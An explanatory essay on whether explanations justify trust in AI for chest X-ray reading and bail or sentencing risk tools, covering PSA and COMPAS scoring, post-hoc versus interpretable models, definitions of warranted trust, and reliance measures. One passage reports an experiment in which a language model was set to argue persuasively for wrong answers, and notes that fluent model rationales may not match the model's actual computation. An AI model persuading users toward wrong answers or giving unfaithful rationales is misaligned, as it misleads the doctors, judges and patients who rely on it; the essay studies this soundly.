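# Explanations and justified trust in AI for medical and sentencing decisions

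## How AI enters medical and sentencing decisions

Hospitals and courts use software that predicts something about a person, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is cancer or whether a defendant will miss a court date. A doctor or judge reads the prediction and decides what to do. A wrong decision can harm someone's health or take away their liberty, so people disagree about what would justify trusting the software. Some want an explanation, meaning information about why the system produced a particular output or how it works in general. Others think good results in testing are enough.

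### An X-ray and a bail hearing

When a clinician uses AI to help read a routine chest X-ray, the software receives the image as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each abnormality it covers, often with a mark over the suspicious area. The clinician then decides whether to order a CT scan. If both miss a tumour, the patient loses months of treatment. If the software raises a false alarm and the clinician accepts it, the patient has an unnecessary scan and perhaps a biopsy. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays found 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, or about one for every 2,400 X-rays. With cancers this rare, a false-alarm rate of 1% would send about 5,000 people for further tests.

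*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The software uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record to produce three risk scores. A fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation. A defendant who cannot pay cash bail stays in jail, possibly for no reason, while a mistaken release can lead to a new crime against a stranger.

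In both cases a human makes the decision, and courts elsewhere intend to keep it that way. The October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, commits judges to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making".

### The tools in use

Most of the medical AI the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised works on images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, 331 of them in 2025. Radiology made up 77.5% of authorisations from 2023 to 2025. Authorisation lets a company sell a device but does not mean that hospitals use it. Other systems work on signals or records. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*,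 describe one that forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave, and others that give early warning of sepsis or kidney injury. Language models such as ChatGPT take notes or questions as text and produce prose, so a single answer can contain a diagnosis, a recommendation and reasons for both.

Courts use much simpler software, mostly risk assessment instruments that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on these instruments and concluded that most are classical statistical formulas. They found only one working system that uses advanced machine learning, a Pennsylvania parole tool that combines the results of many decision trees. This is probably partly because machine learning has the biggest advantage on images, sound and text, whereas courts have a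 short list of facts such as age, past crimes and employment.

The formulas predict moderately well. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended (or missed court) had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments.

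The instrument in Dane County is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is short enough to print in full. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that now supports the tool, researchers could use only about half of those records, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each of the three outcomes:

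| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
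| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The point totals for missing court and for a new arrest each convert to a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. A total of four or more points for a new violent arrest triggers a "violence flag".

A hypothetical 21-year-old is arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one hearing last year. His points for missing court are 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which convert to a score of 4. His points for a new arrest are 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, which convert to a score of 5. If he were 23, that score would be 4. His 2 points for a new violent arrest are too few to trigger a flag. His lawyer can check these sums by hand and notice if someone else's conviction has been counted as his.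 Court staff must use an automated calculator to avoid mistakes, and under the *PSA Requirements* (2022) every report must show the person's result on all nine factors.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. It too adds up weighted factors. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives this form for the violence score, here with separate labels for the weights:

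score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of non-compliance

The guide does not give the values of the weights. The software ranks the result against a reference group of offenders that the agency chose and reports a decile. Typically, 1–4 is low risk, 5–7 is medium and 8–10 is high. A score of 8 means that the result falls in the eighth decile of the reference group, not that the person has an 80% chance of committing a new crime.

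Age strongly affects the violence score. The guide gives the example of a 51-year-old man whose history of violence is in the top decile but who was first arrested at 33. His violence score is 3, but it would be 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. The score also leaves out the current offence, because Northpointe found that it did little to predict later violence in general. Rudin (2018) suspects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that many judges do not know about this omission.

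### Bail is not sentencing

The PSA is only for decisions before trial, and its scores concern whether the defendant will return to court and avoid arrest in the meantime. Sentencing comes after a conviction, when the judge must also consider punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation, and a risk score is relevant to only part of that. COMPAS is used at both stages. Its pretrial scale includes drug history, employment and time living in the community, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers the use of COMPAS in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

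Much of the evidence about courts concerns bail. *Where are PRAI being used* reports that at least one pretrial tool is in use in most US states, and a missed hearing is a clear event that researchers can count. No comparable event shows that a sentence was correct. Findings about bail therefore apply to the predictive part of sentencing but much less to the rest.

### Two kinds of opacity

People call both the X-ray classifier and COMPAS "black boxes", but for different reasons. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models that are proprietary. A typical image classifier contains millions of numerical weights, and a hospital that had all of them still could not follow how the model reached its score. COMPAS is proprietary but seems to be simple, so publishing its weights would let anyone check a score, as they can with the PSA. A commercial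 X-ray tool can easily be both proprietary and too complicated to follow.

Secrecy does damage even when the formula is simple. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct COMPAS from records in Broward County, Florida. If the formula in the COMPAS guide were right, the lowest raw score for general risk at each age should fall along a straight line. Instead, it fell by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. The news organisation ProPublica had assumed a straight line when it accused COMPAS of racial bias, so its statistical argument may have rested on a mistake. The reconstruction also depends on assumptions that only Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, could check.

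Northpointe replied that the equation was an informal description and that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that "agency" does not include the person being scored. One Wisconsin defendant took this complaint to court without success.

People scored by COMPAS cannot check their scores, but they may have good reason to want to. COMPAS collects 137 items, and Rudin notes that even a 1% rate of typing errors would leave more than half of the questionnaires with a mistake. If errors are independent, the share is about three in four. The violence score uses at most 26 of the items, which lowers the figure to about 23%.

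### What an explanation can look like

Suppose a system uses a 64-year-old former smoker's X-ray, age and smoking history to estimate that she has a 62% chance of lung cancer. It flags anyone above 50%. Her doctor could get several kinds of explanation.

Feature weights divide the score among the inputs. If the average patient scores 5% and this patient scores 62%, the display might credit 40 points of the difference to the image, 12 to smoking and 5 to age. SHAP, a common method, works this way. LIME, another method, alters the case slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

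A heat map (or saliency map) colours the parts of the image that most affected the score. This can expose a model that gives correct answers for bad reasons. Abgrall and colleagues describe how researchers used such maps, along with other methods, to find that some models for detecting COVID-19 relied on the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. But a map shows only where the influential pixels are. If it highlights the patient's upper right lung, the doctor still does not know whether the model responded to a tumour or an old scar.

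A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, if she had never smoked, the score would have been 47% and the system would not have raised a flag. This explains the model's behaviour, not the causes of her disease. The system could also retrieve similar past cases, such as five X-rays that resemble hers, four of which turned out to show cancer. The doctor can then judge whether the resemblance is close enough to be useful. A language model could also write a rationale, such as "irregular 14 mm opacity in the right upper lobe of a former smoker; CT advised". This is the easiest explanation to read and sounds like a colleague's, but it may not match the calculation behind the score.

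Any of these is a post-hoc explanation if a separate method produces it after an opaque model has given its output. An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. The PSA is an example, since its points table is both the model and the explanation. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible, because a post-hoc explanation is an approximation and can lack faithfulness, meaning that it misdescribes what the model did. Her example is a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Since all three are correlated in US data, an explanation that cites race could reproduce the model's predictions quite well and still be wrong about how the model works.

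This advice is easier to follow in court than in radiology. Courts already have short lists of meaningful facts, and Rudin reports that a three-rule model using little more than age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define for images, but thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy.

### Trust and reliance

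*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that researchers should measure trust, which is an attitude, with questionnaires, and reliance, which is a behaviour, by what people do with the advice. One measure of reliance is "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If the doctor first put the risk at 20%, saw the system's estimate of 62% and settled on 41%, she moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

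Trust and reliance do not always go together. A doctor on a busy night shift may have to rely on a system that she does not much trust, a possibility that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also raises. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, found that participants' stated trust did not match their behaviour in several studies, and that most researchers measure only stated trust. So a study showing that explanations make clinicians feel more confident does not show whether the explanations improve their decisions.

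Patients and defendants need appropriate reliance, meaning that the doctor or judge follows the AI's advice when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, which a persuasive explanation could well encourage. The attitude that matches appropriate reliance would be warranted trust, which rises and falls with how well the system works.

Researchers have not settled whether explanations help people trust AI when it deserves trust and distrust it when it does not. Computer scientists can test, without involving doctors or judges, whether an explanation accurately describes the model. Experimenters can plant wrong advice among cases with known answers and count how often people follow it, but these decisions do not affect real patients or defendants. Studies of working courts and hospitals examine decisions with real consequences, but often lack the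 outcome data needed to determine who was right. Surveys record what clinicians, patients and the public want from these systems, and the law determines what explanation, if any, they can demand.

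## What it means for trust in AI to be justified

People misjudged how far to trust machines long before machine learning. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes early studies in which people followed clearly wrong advice from computer decision aids, and accidents in which operators wrongly ignored control systems. Researchers began to call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do, but they still have not agreed on a definition.

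Trust can also match a system's performance by accident. A doctor may trust a good system because its screen looks professional. Her trust is at the right level, but it would stay there if a software update made the system worse. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) offers a definition that excludes such accidents.

### Risk, anticipation and the contract

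Under a common definition of trust between people, A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts vulnerability to what B does. Vulnerability means that something bad could happen and that A knows it. A doctor who uses software to read a chest X-ray is vulnerable because the software could miss a tumour and she could send a sick patient home. If she has already seen the tumour and will order a CT scan whatever the software returns, she is not depending on the software, so her decision does not involve trusting it.

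This requirement rules out a good deal of research. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They judged only two or three of the seven text datasets in a benchmark for studying explanations suitable for studying trust. In the others, people could easily do the task without help, or a mistake would do no harm. One suitable task was to read a report of a clinical trial and work out whether the treatment had an effect.

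People accept the risk because they want to anticipate what the system will do without redoing its work. People who distrust the system believe it may fail, so they avoid depending on it. Someone who has never heard of the system neither trusts nor distrusts it.

The contract is the behaviour that the person expects from the system. A system can fulfil one contract but not another. The researcher Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, trusts his word processor with short documents but expects it to crash on long ones. X-ray software might find large tumours reliably but miss small ones. A pretrial instrument with an AUC of 0.7 can fulfil the contract "ranks defendants better than guessing" but not "identifies the people who will miss court". Jacovi and colleagues therefore want developers to state the contract openly. They suggest the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy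 AI, which cover areas such as accuracy, privacy and non-discrimination, as a source of useful contracts.

### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues use an example to show that an explanation can change what a person may reasonably trust a model to do, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 right. A coin would do as well, so nobody should trust the model to be right. Then an explanation reveals that the model relies on a sign that is informative in one group of patients and misleading in another:

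| Group | Cases | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 200 | 100 | 100 |

A doctor who knows this can follow the model in group A, getting 90 cases right, and rely on her own judgment in group B. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, she gets 70 cases right in group B and 160 in total, compared with 140 without the model. Because the questions are yes-or-no, she could instead reverse the model's answers in group B and get 180 right in total, though most doctors would be reluctant to explain this approach to a patient.

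The model's accuracy is still 50%, but the doctor can now trust it to meet a narrower contract, "right in 90% of cases in group A", and she has good reason to distrust it in group B. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than on its general performance.

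The example supports explanations less than it seems to. A table of test results for each group would give the doctor the same information without explaining how the model reasons. Jacovi and colleagues note that a model could achieve the same effect by reporting probabilities that match how often it is right. An explanation is more useful when nobody thought to test the two groups separately, or when the cause of the errors suggests they will also occur in untested cases.

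### What makes trust warranted

In this account, trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is something a person has in it, and either can exist without the other. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that changing the system's ability to keep the contract could in principle change the person's trust.

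If a doctor trusts software because its interface looks professional, her trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent, because it would not change if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone. She will often be trusting good software, since a company with a large budget can pay for both a good interface and a good model.

Sociologists usually consider trust between people justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues reject this test for AI. Capable and well-meaning people can still let someone down because they catch a cold, which makes it hard to decide whether they deserved trust, whereas an AI system has no intentions and its capabilities are well defined. The causal definition also handles luck better. If a doctor trusts a poor classifier and happens to see a run of easy cases, her trust is not betrayed, but it was still unwarranted.

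Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and it can make a flawed system usable. If software works badly on images from portable X-ray machines and a doctor distrusts it on those images for that reason, the doctor can still use it on other images.

### Two routes to warranted trust

Intrinsic trust comes from understanding a system's reasoning and finding it sound. The user must understand the reasoning the model actually used, and that reasoning must match what she already considers good reasoning for the task.

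Either condition can fail while the other holds. If a post-hoc explanation is unfaithful, a doctor may fully approve of reasoning that the model did not use. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for choosing a cancer treatment and still gain no intrinsic trust, because he has no standards for judging it. A defence lawyer can follow the points table of the Public Safety Assessment, but she may think it wrong to add two points for her client being 22.

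The standards behind intrinsic trust do not have to be detailed. One example from Jacovi and colleagues is the belief that the number of commas in a text should not affect a decision about its content. The standards can also be mistaken, which is a weakness of basing trust on them. A doctor could withhold intrinsic trust from a model that detects a real but unfamiliar sign of disease, and give it to one whose reasoning reflects a common medical misconception.

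People seem to care about reasons separately from conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people about their values and then showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday moral dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. When choosing which adviser to ask, participants picked the third most often, in 40% of cases. They were more cautious about handing over control, choosing no adviser in 38% of cases when it would act on their behalf, compared with 12% when they would only consult it.

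These dilemmas had no correct answers, so the preference cannot show that shared reasons lead to better decisions. The researchers also generated the replies by pairing each option with each value, so the reasons participants liked did not describe how any system had reached a decision. Because agreeable reasons are so easy to produce, a user's approval of an explanation is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

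Extrinsic trust comes from a system's observed behaviour, and Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation. It is justified only if the system keeps the contract and the evaluation is one that only such a system could pass. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, the system's record in use or its results on a test set. A record in use covers realistic cases, but nobody controls which cases come up, and the correct answers may be missing. A test set has known answers, and its designers can make it test a particular contract, for example by comparing performance on patients of different races.

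Data can support extrinsic trust only if the cases are representative and correctly labelled, conditions do not change much afterwards, and the measure fits the contract. If a hospital tests X-ray software on images from its own scanners and then buys new scanners, the old results may no longer apply. The hospital also cannot tell from overall accuracy alone whether the software works equally well for men and women.

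Software that explains an AI's output needs the same scrutiny as the AI itself. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* argues that the software's developers should specify when an explanation can and cannot be trusted. A doctor who uses heat maps relies on two pieces of software, one that scores the X-ray and one that draws the map, and either can fail.

### Testing for warrant

The causal definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, change the system's real quality, and measure trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted.

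The invented figures below show how much two groups of doctors might trust a classifier, on a scale from 0 to 100, if researchers cut its accuracy from 90% to 60%. One group sees monthly audits of the classifier's errors. The other sees no audits and likes the interface.

| Doctors | Trust at 90% accuracy | Trust at 60% accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| See audits | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Like the interface | 80 | 78 | −2 |

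Both groups start with the same trust in the same software and differ only on the second measurement. The first group's trust is at least partly warranted, while the second group's is almost entirely unwarranted.

The test is hard to run in a hospital because nobody should degrade software that patients depend on. It can also mislead researchers who measure trust too soon. Doctors who would notice the decline within a month may seem to have unwarranted trust after a day. The dissertation *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions* reports that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so they rely on a system too much or too little for a while.

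Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to running this test, though they gave different people advisers of different quality instead of changing the quality of one adviser. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5. For each student, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers counted how often students switched to the model's answer. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another.

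| Model's accuracy in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 0% | 61% | 89% |

The adviser's record affected how much students relied on it only when they received feedback. Even then, most gave in to an adviser that had been wrong all four times, partly because they had felt very unsure about the last question.

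The pattern held in a further experiment, in which Jones and colleagues randomly chose which students received feedback. At the end, the model argued against an answer that the student had got right with high confidence. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave in if the model had been accurate earlier and 21% if it had been inaccurate. Among those who received none, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

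So the students adjusted their reliance to the adviser's record only when they found out the correct answers. Doctors often find out late, and judges may never find out. But the students had little at stake, so by Jacovi and colleagues' standard the experiment measured something less than trust. Experienced doctors with a patient in front of them may be more alert.

### Trust as checking less

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) build on the causal definition but find it incomplete. They define trust as relying on something while monitoring it less. A doctor who orders a scan whenever the software raises a flag, without looking at the image, shows high trust, while one who re-reads every image shows little. This view is attractive partly because researchers can measure monitoring directly.

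The reduced monitoring must also come from a belief that the system is trustworthy. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who checks a system very little because she has used it many times, learned its patterns of error and discussed its workings with the engineers. Another physician checks just as little because colleagues praised the system, but only the first has good grounds for doing so. A doctor who has read good test results but is not free to check the system, and wishes she could, does not fully trust it in this sense, because her lack of monitoring has nothing to do with her belief.

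A causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any particular level of trust. Suppose a doctor re-reads 5 of every 100 images while the software is 90% accurate, and 10 of every 100 after its accuracy falls to 60%. Her trust has responded to the decline, so it passes the manipulation test. Yet the software now makes 40 mistakes per 100 images, and she leaves at least 30 of those mistakes unchecked. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who stops checking because a new feature displays summary statistics about the training data, and they count this trust as warranted but not justified.

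They therefore require justification as well as warrant. The person needs good grounds for believing the system trustworthy, and those grounds must be strong enough to support giving up as much checking as she has. The grounds could be evidence that the system is usually right, as in a theory called computational reliabilism. Trust that has both warrant and justification is justified trust.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations help a doctor reach this standard. A doctor can learn how often the system is right from test results, but not from an explanation of one output. A doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is also monitoring the system, which by their definition is the opposite of trusting it. Developers can use explanations to find and fix faults, but the doctor's reason to trust the improved model is then that it does well in tests.

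The argument about monitoring depends on Ferrario and Loi's definition of trust. A doctor might study a model's explanations for a month, find them sound and check the model less from then on. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can raise later trust only by leading to a more reliable model, and that tests must confirm the improvement. This is persuasive when the contract is accuracy, but less so for other contracts. For example, the points table of the Public Safety Assessment shows that race is not among its factors, so a lawyer who has read it once can justifiably stop checking for race without an accuracy test.

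Ferrario and Loi think explanations can do more for the public's trust in the pair of AI and user, which they call the "AI-user dyad". A patient normally relies on a doctor who uses software, not on software alone. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the AI because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. Then a heat map shows him that the pixels that most influenced the AI are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. He checks the AI because he does not fully trust it, and this makes the pair more reliable, which is part of why the patient can trust the pair.

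### Do explanations make the pair more reliable?

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, so a doctor who always follows it gets 90 right. If explanations lead her to overrule it in 12 cases, and the AI was wrong in 8 of them, the pair gets 94 right. If it was wrong in only 4, the pair gets 86. To do better than always following the AI, she must reject its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects its right ones, because it gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

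The dermatologist's heat map helps because it shows an obvious fault. If the AI had based its answer on the lesion but misclassified it, the map would not have revealed the error. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that it is an empirical question whether explanations expose enough errors to improve the decisions people make with AI.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, measured how 19 intensive care physicians monitored an AI by recording where they looked during simulated cases. The physicians chose drug and fluid doses, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change the doses. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704. But almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations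 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to detect reliably with 19 people. The physicians may have recognised the bad advice from their medical knowledge. Every physician saw explanations, so the study cannot show what would have happened without them.

Reasons can also make bad advice more convincing. In Jones and colleagues' randomized experiment, some students discussed each question with a language model, while others saw only its answer. The model's final answer was always wrong, but students accepted it 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after seeing the answer alone. A conversation with a model that is trying to persuade is more than an explanation, but a fluent rationale from a language model has some of the same persuasive effect.

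The broader research is not encouraging either. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments and lists two common kinds of explanation, feature weights and similar examples, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. The interventions it lists as helpful include second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they accept advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points without helping people tell right advice from wrong.

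The best evidence for the claim comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan, 2025), which tested lay people on science questions and doctors on diagnoses. The assistant gave an explanation supporting its advice when the user's trust was low and an explanation against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. But an explanation against the AI's answer works by making the user reconsider, and it can do that without describing how the model reached the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence for giving users well-timed arguments than for showing them how the model works.

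Explanations can therefore improve the pair's decisions under some conditions, but there is little reason to expect that they generally do. Ferrario and Loi also suggest that, since patients cannot get large amounts of test data about a particular doctor working with an AI, explainability can serve as a proxy for the pair's reliability. This suggestion is weaker if explanations don't generally help, because explainability can be a proxy only if someone has first shown that pairs with explanations make better decisions.

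### Measuring appropriate reliance

Some measures, such as weight of advice, show how much people rely on AI but not whether they are right to rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another such measure, the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do. The person answers alone, sees the advice and answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

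relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was correct

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was correct at first and the AI was wrong

A score of 1 on both is perfect. Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays, first alone and then with AI advice:

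| Doctor at first | AI | Cases | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18/30 = 0.6 and her relative self-reliance is 7/10 = 0.7. She ends with 80 right answers, compared with 65 on her own and 85 for the AI.

Now suppose explanations make the AI more persuasive. She accepts 24 of the 30 useful corrections but resists only 4 of the 10 pieces of wrong advice. Her relative AI reliance rises to 0.8, her relative self-reliance falls to 0.4, and her total rises to 83. A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement, although she has become worse at resisting wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment. People who saw explanations with examples accepted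 correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

If the doctor followed the AI every time, she would score 1 and 0 and get 85 right, the highest total. Good results for a pair therefore do not prove good judgement. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) makes this point about an earlier study in which explanations had improved decisions. The AI in that study was much better than the people, so even an indiscriminate increase in trust helped. In the 2020 paper's own experiment, people were 63% accurate and the AI was 75% accurate, and explanations brought no detectable improvement.

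*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely, and failing to tell good advice from bad. The doctor in the table loses accuracy in both ways. She and the AI disagree at first in 40 cases. She follows the AI in 21 of them and ends up right in 25 of the 40. If she had followed it in 21 cases chosen at random, she would have been right in about 20, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad. But she would have been right in 30 if she had always followed the AI. Unless she becomes much better at spotting its errors, she should follow it more.

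The ratios also leave out the five cases in which the doctor and the AI were both wrong, which could include the tumours that both missed. An older approach, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls the traditional view, includes these cases because it counts any final agreement with wrong advice as overreliance. But it cannot distinguish a doctor who gave in to the AI from one who would have made the same mistake alone. Ten of the 22 studies in the review used the traditional view and ten used the ratios, which makes their results hard to compare. Both approaches require ground truth, meaning the correct answer to check a decision against.

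### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

A questionnaire is much easier to use because it needs no correct answers, but a single rating records only a person's present level of trust. Whether that trust is warranted depends on how it would change with the system's quality. Suppose two doctors both rate their trust in a system at 6 out of 7. If the system became much worse, one would lower her rating to 3 and the other would leave it at 6. Their current ratings don't show this difference.

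Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust in the AI and how often they followed its advice, so stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. The intensive care physicians' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

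Counting decisions alone does not show whether trust is justified. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls it "warranted trust" whenever a person switches to the AI's correct answer. By that count, someone who always switches has perfect warranted trust whenever the AI is correct, even if she would switch just as readily for a useless system.

Questionnaires can sometimes detect differences that do not show in behaviour. Without feedback, the students in the study by Jones and colleagues gave in equally often to advisers that had always been right and advisers that had always been wrong. Yet when asked to rate how often the adviser had been incorrect on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the accurate one 3.0 and the inaccurate one 4.0. Some of them had apparently noticed a difference without acting on it. A questionnaire could therefore provide evidence that trust is warranted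 if researchers used it before and after a real change in the system's quality.

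## What changes when there is no ground truth to test against

Every measure of appropriate reliance assumes that somebody knows the right answer, but for many medical and legal decisions nobody does, for one of three reasons. The outcome may be unobserved. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can find out whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. The answer may be disputed. The label on an X-ray is often one radiologist's opinion, and a second radiologist might disagree. Or the question may be about values, such as how severe a just sentence is, and have no factual answer.

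All of these weaken extrinsic trust, because it depends on checking what a system does. One response is to check how the system reasons instead, and to require that its users be able to judge that reasoning. The case for this response is much stronger for some kinds of missing ground truth than for others.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

Judges see 100 defendants with the same risk score and release 60 of them. Of those 60, 12 (20%) reoffend. The other 40 stay in jail, so nobody learns what they would have done. If all 100 had been released, the reoffending rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 reoffended, to 52%, if all of them did. A tool that puts the group's risk at 15% and a tool that puts it at 45% are both consistent with the records.

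Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The easy solution is to assume the 40 would have behaved like the 60, which gives 20% again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) made this assumption when they simulated the effects of a sentencing tool in Virginia. The assumption fails if judges notice things missing from the records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If judges interpret these signs well, the people they jail are more dangerous than the people they release with the same score, and the true rate is above 20%.

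The gap in the data also limits which comparisons researchers can make. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, but there were no records when the software would have approved a loan that the officer had refused. Similarly, in court, researchers can check an algorithm where it is stricter than the judges but not where it is more lenient. This is unfortunate because Virginia adopted its tool mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison.

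An algorithm might have released 50 of the 60 people the judges released, plus 20 of the 40 they jailed. If 8 of the 50 reoffended, then between 8 and 28 of the algorithm's 70 releases (11% to 40%) would have reoffended, because we can't observe what the 20 jailed people would have done. Of the people the judges released, 20% reoffended, so the algorithm could be much better or much worse. The range widens with each person the judges jailed whom the algorithm would have released.

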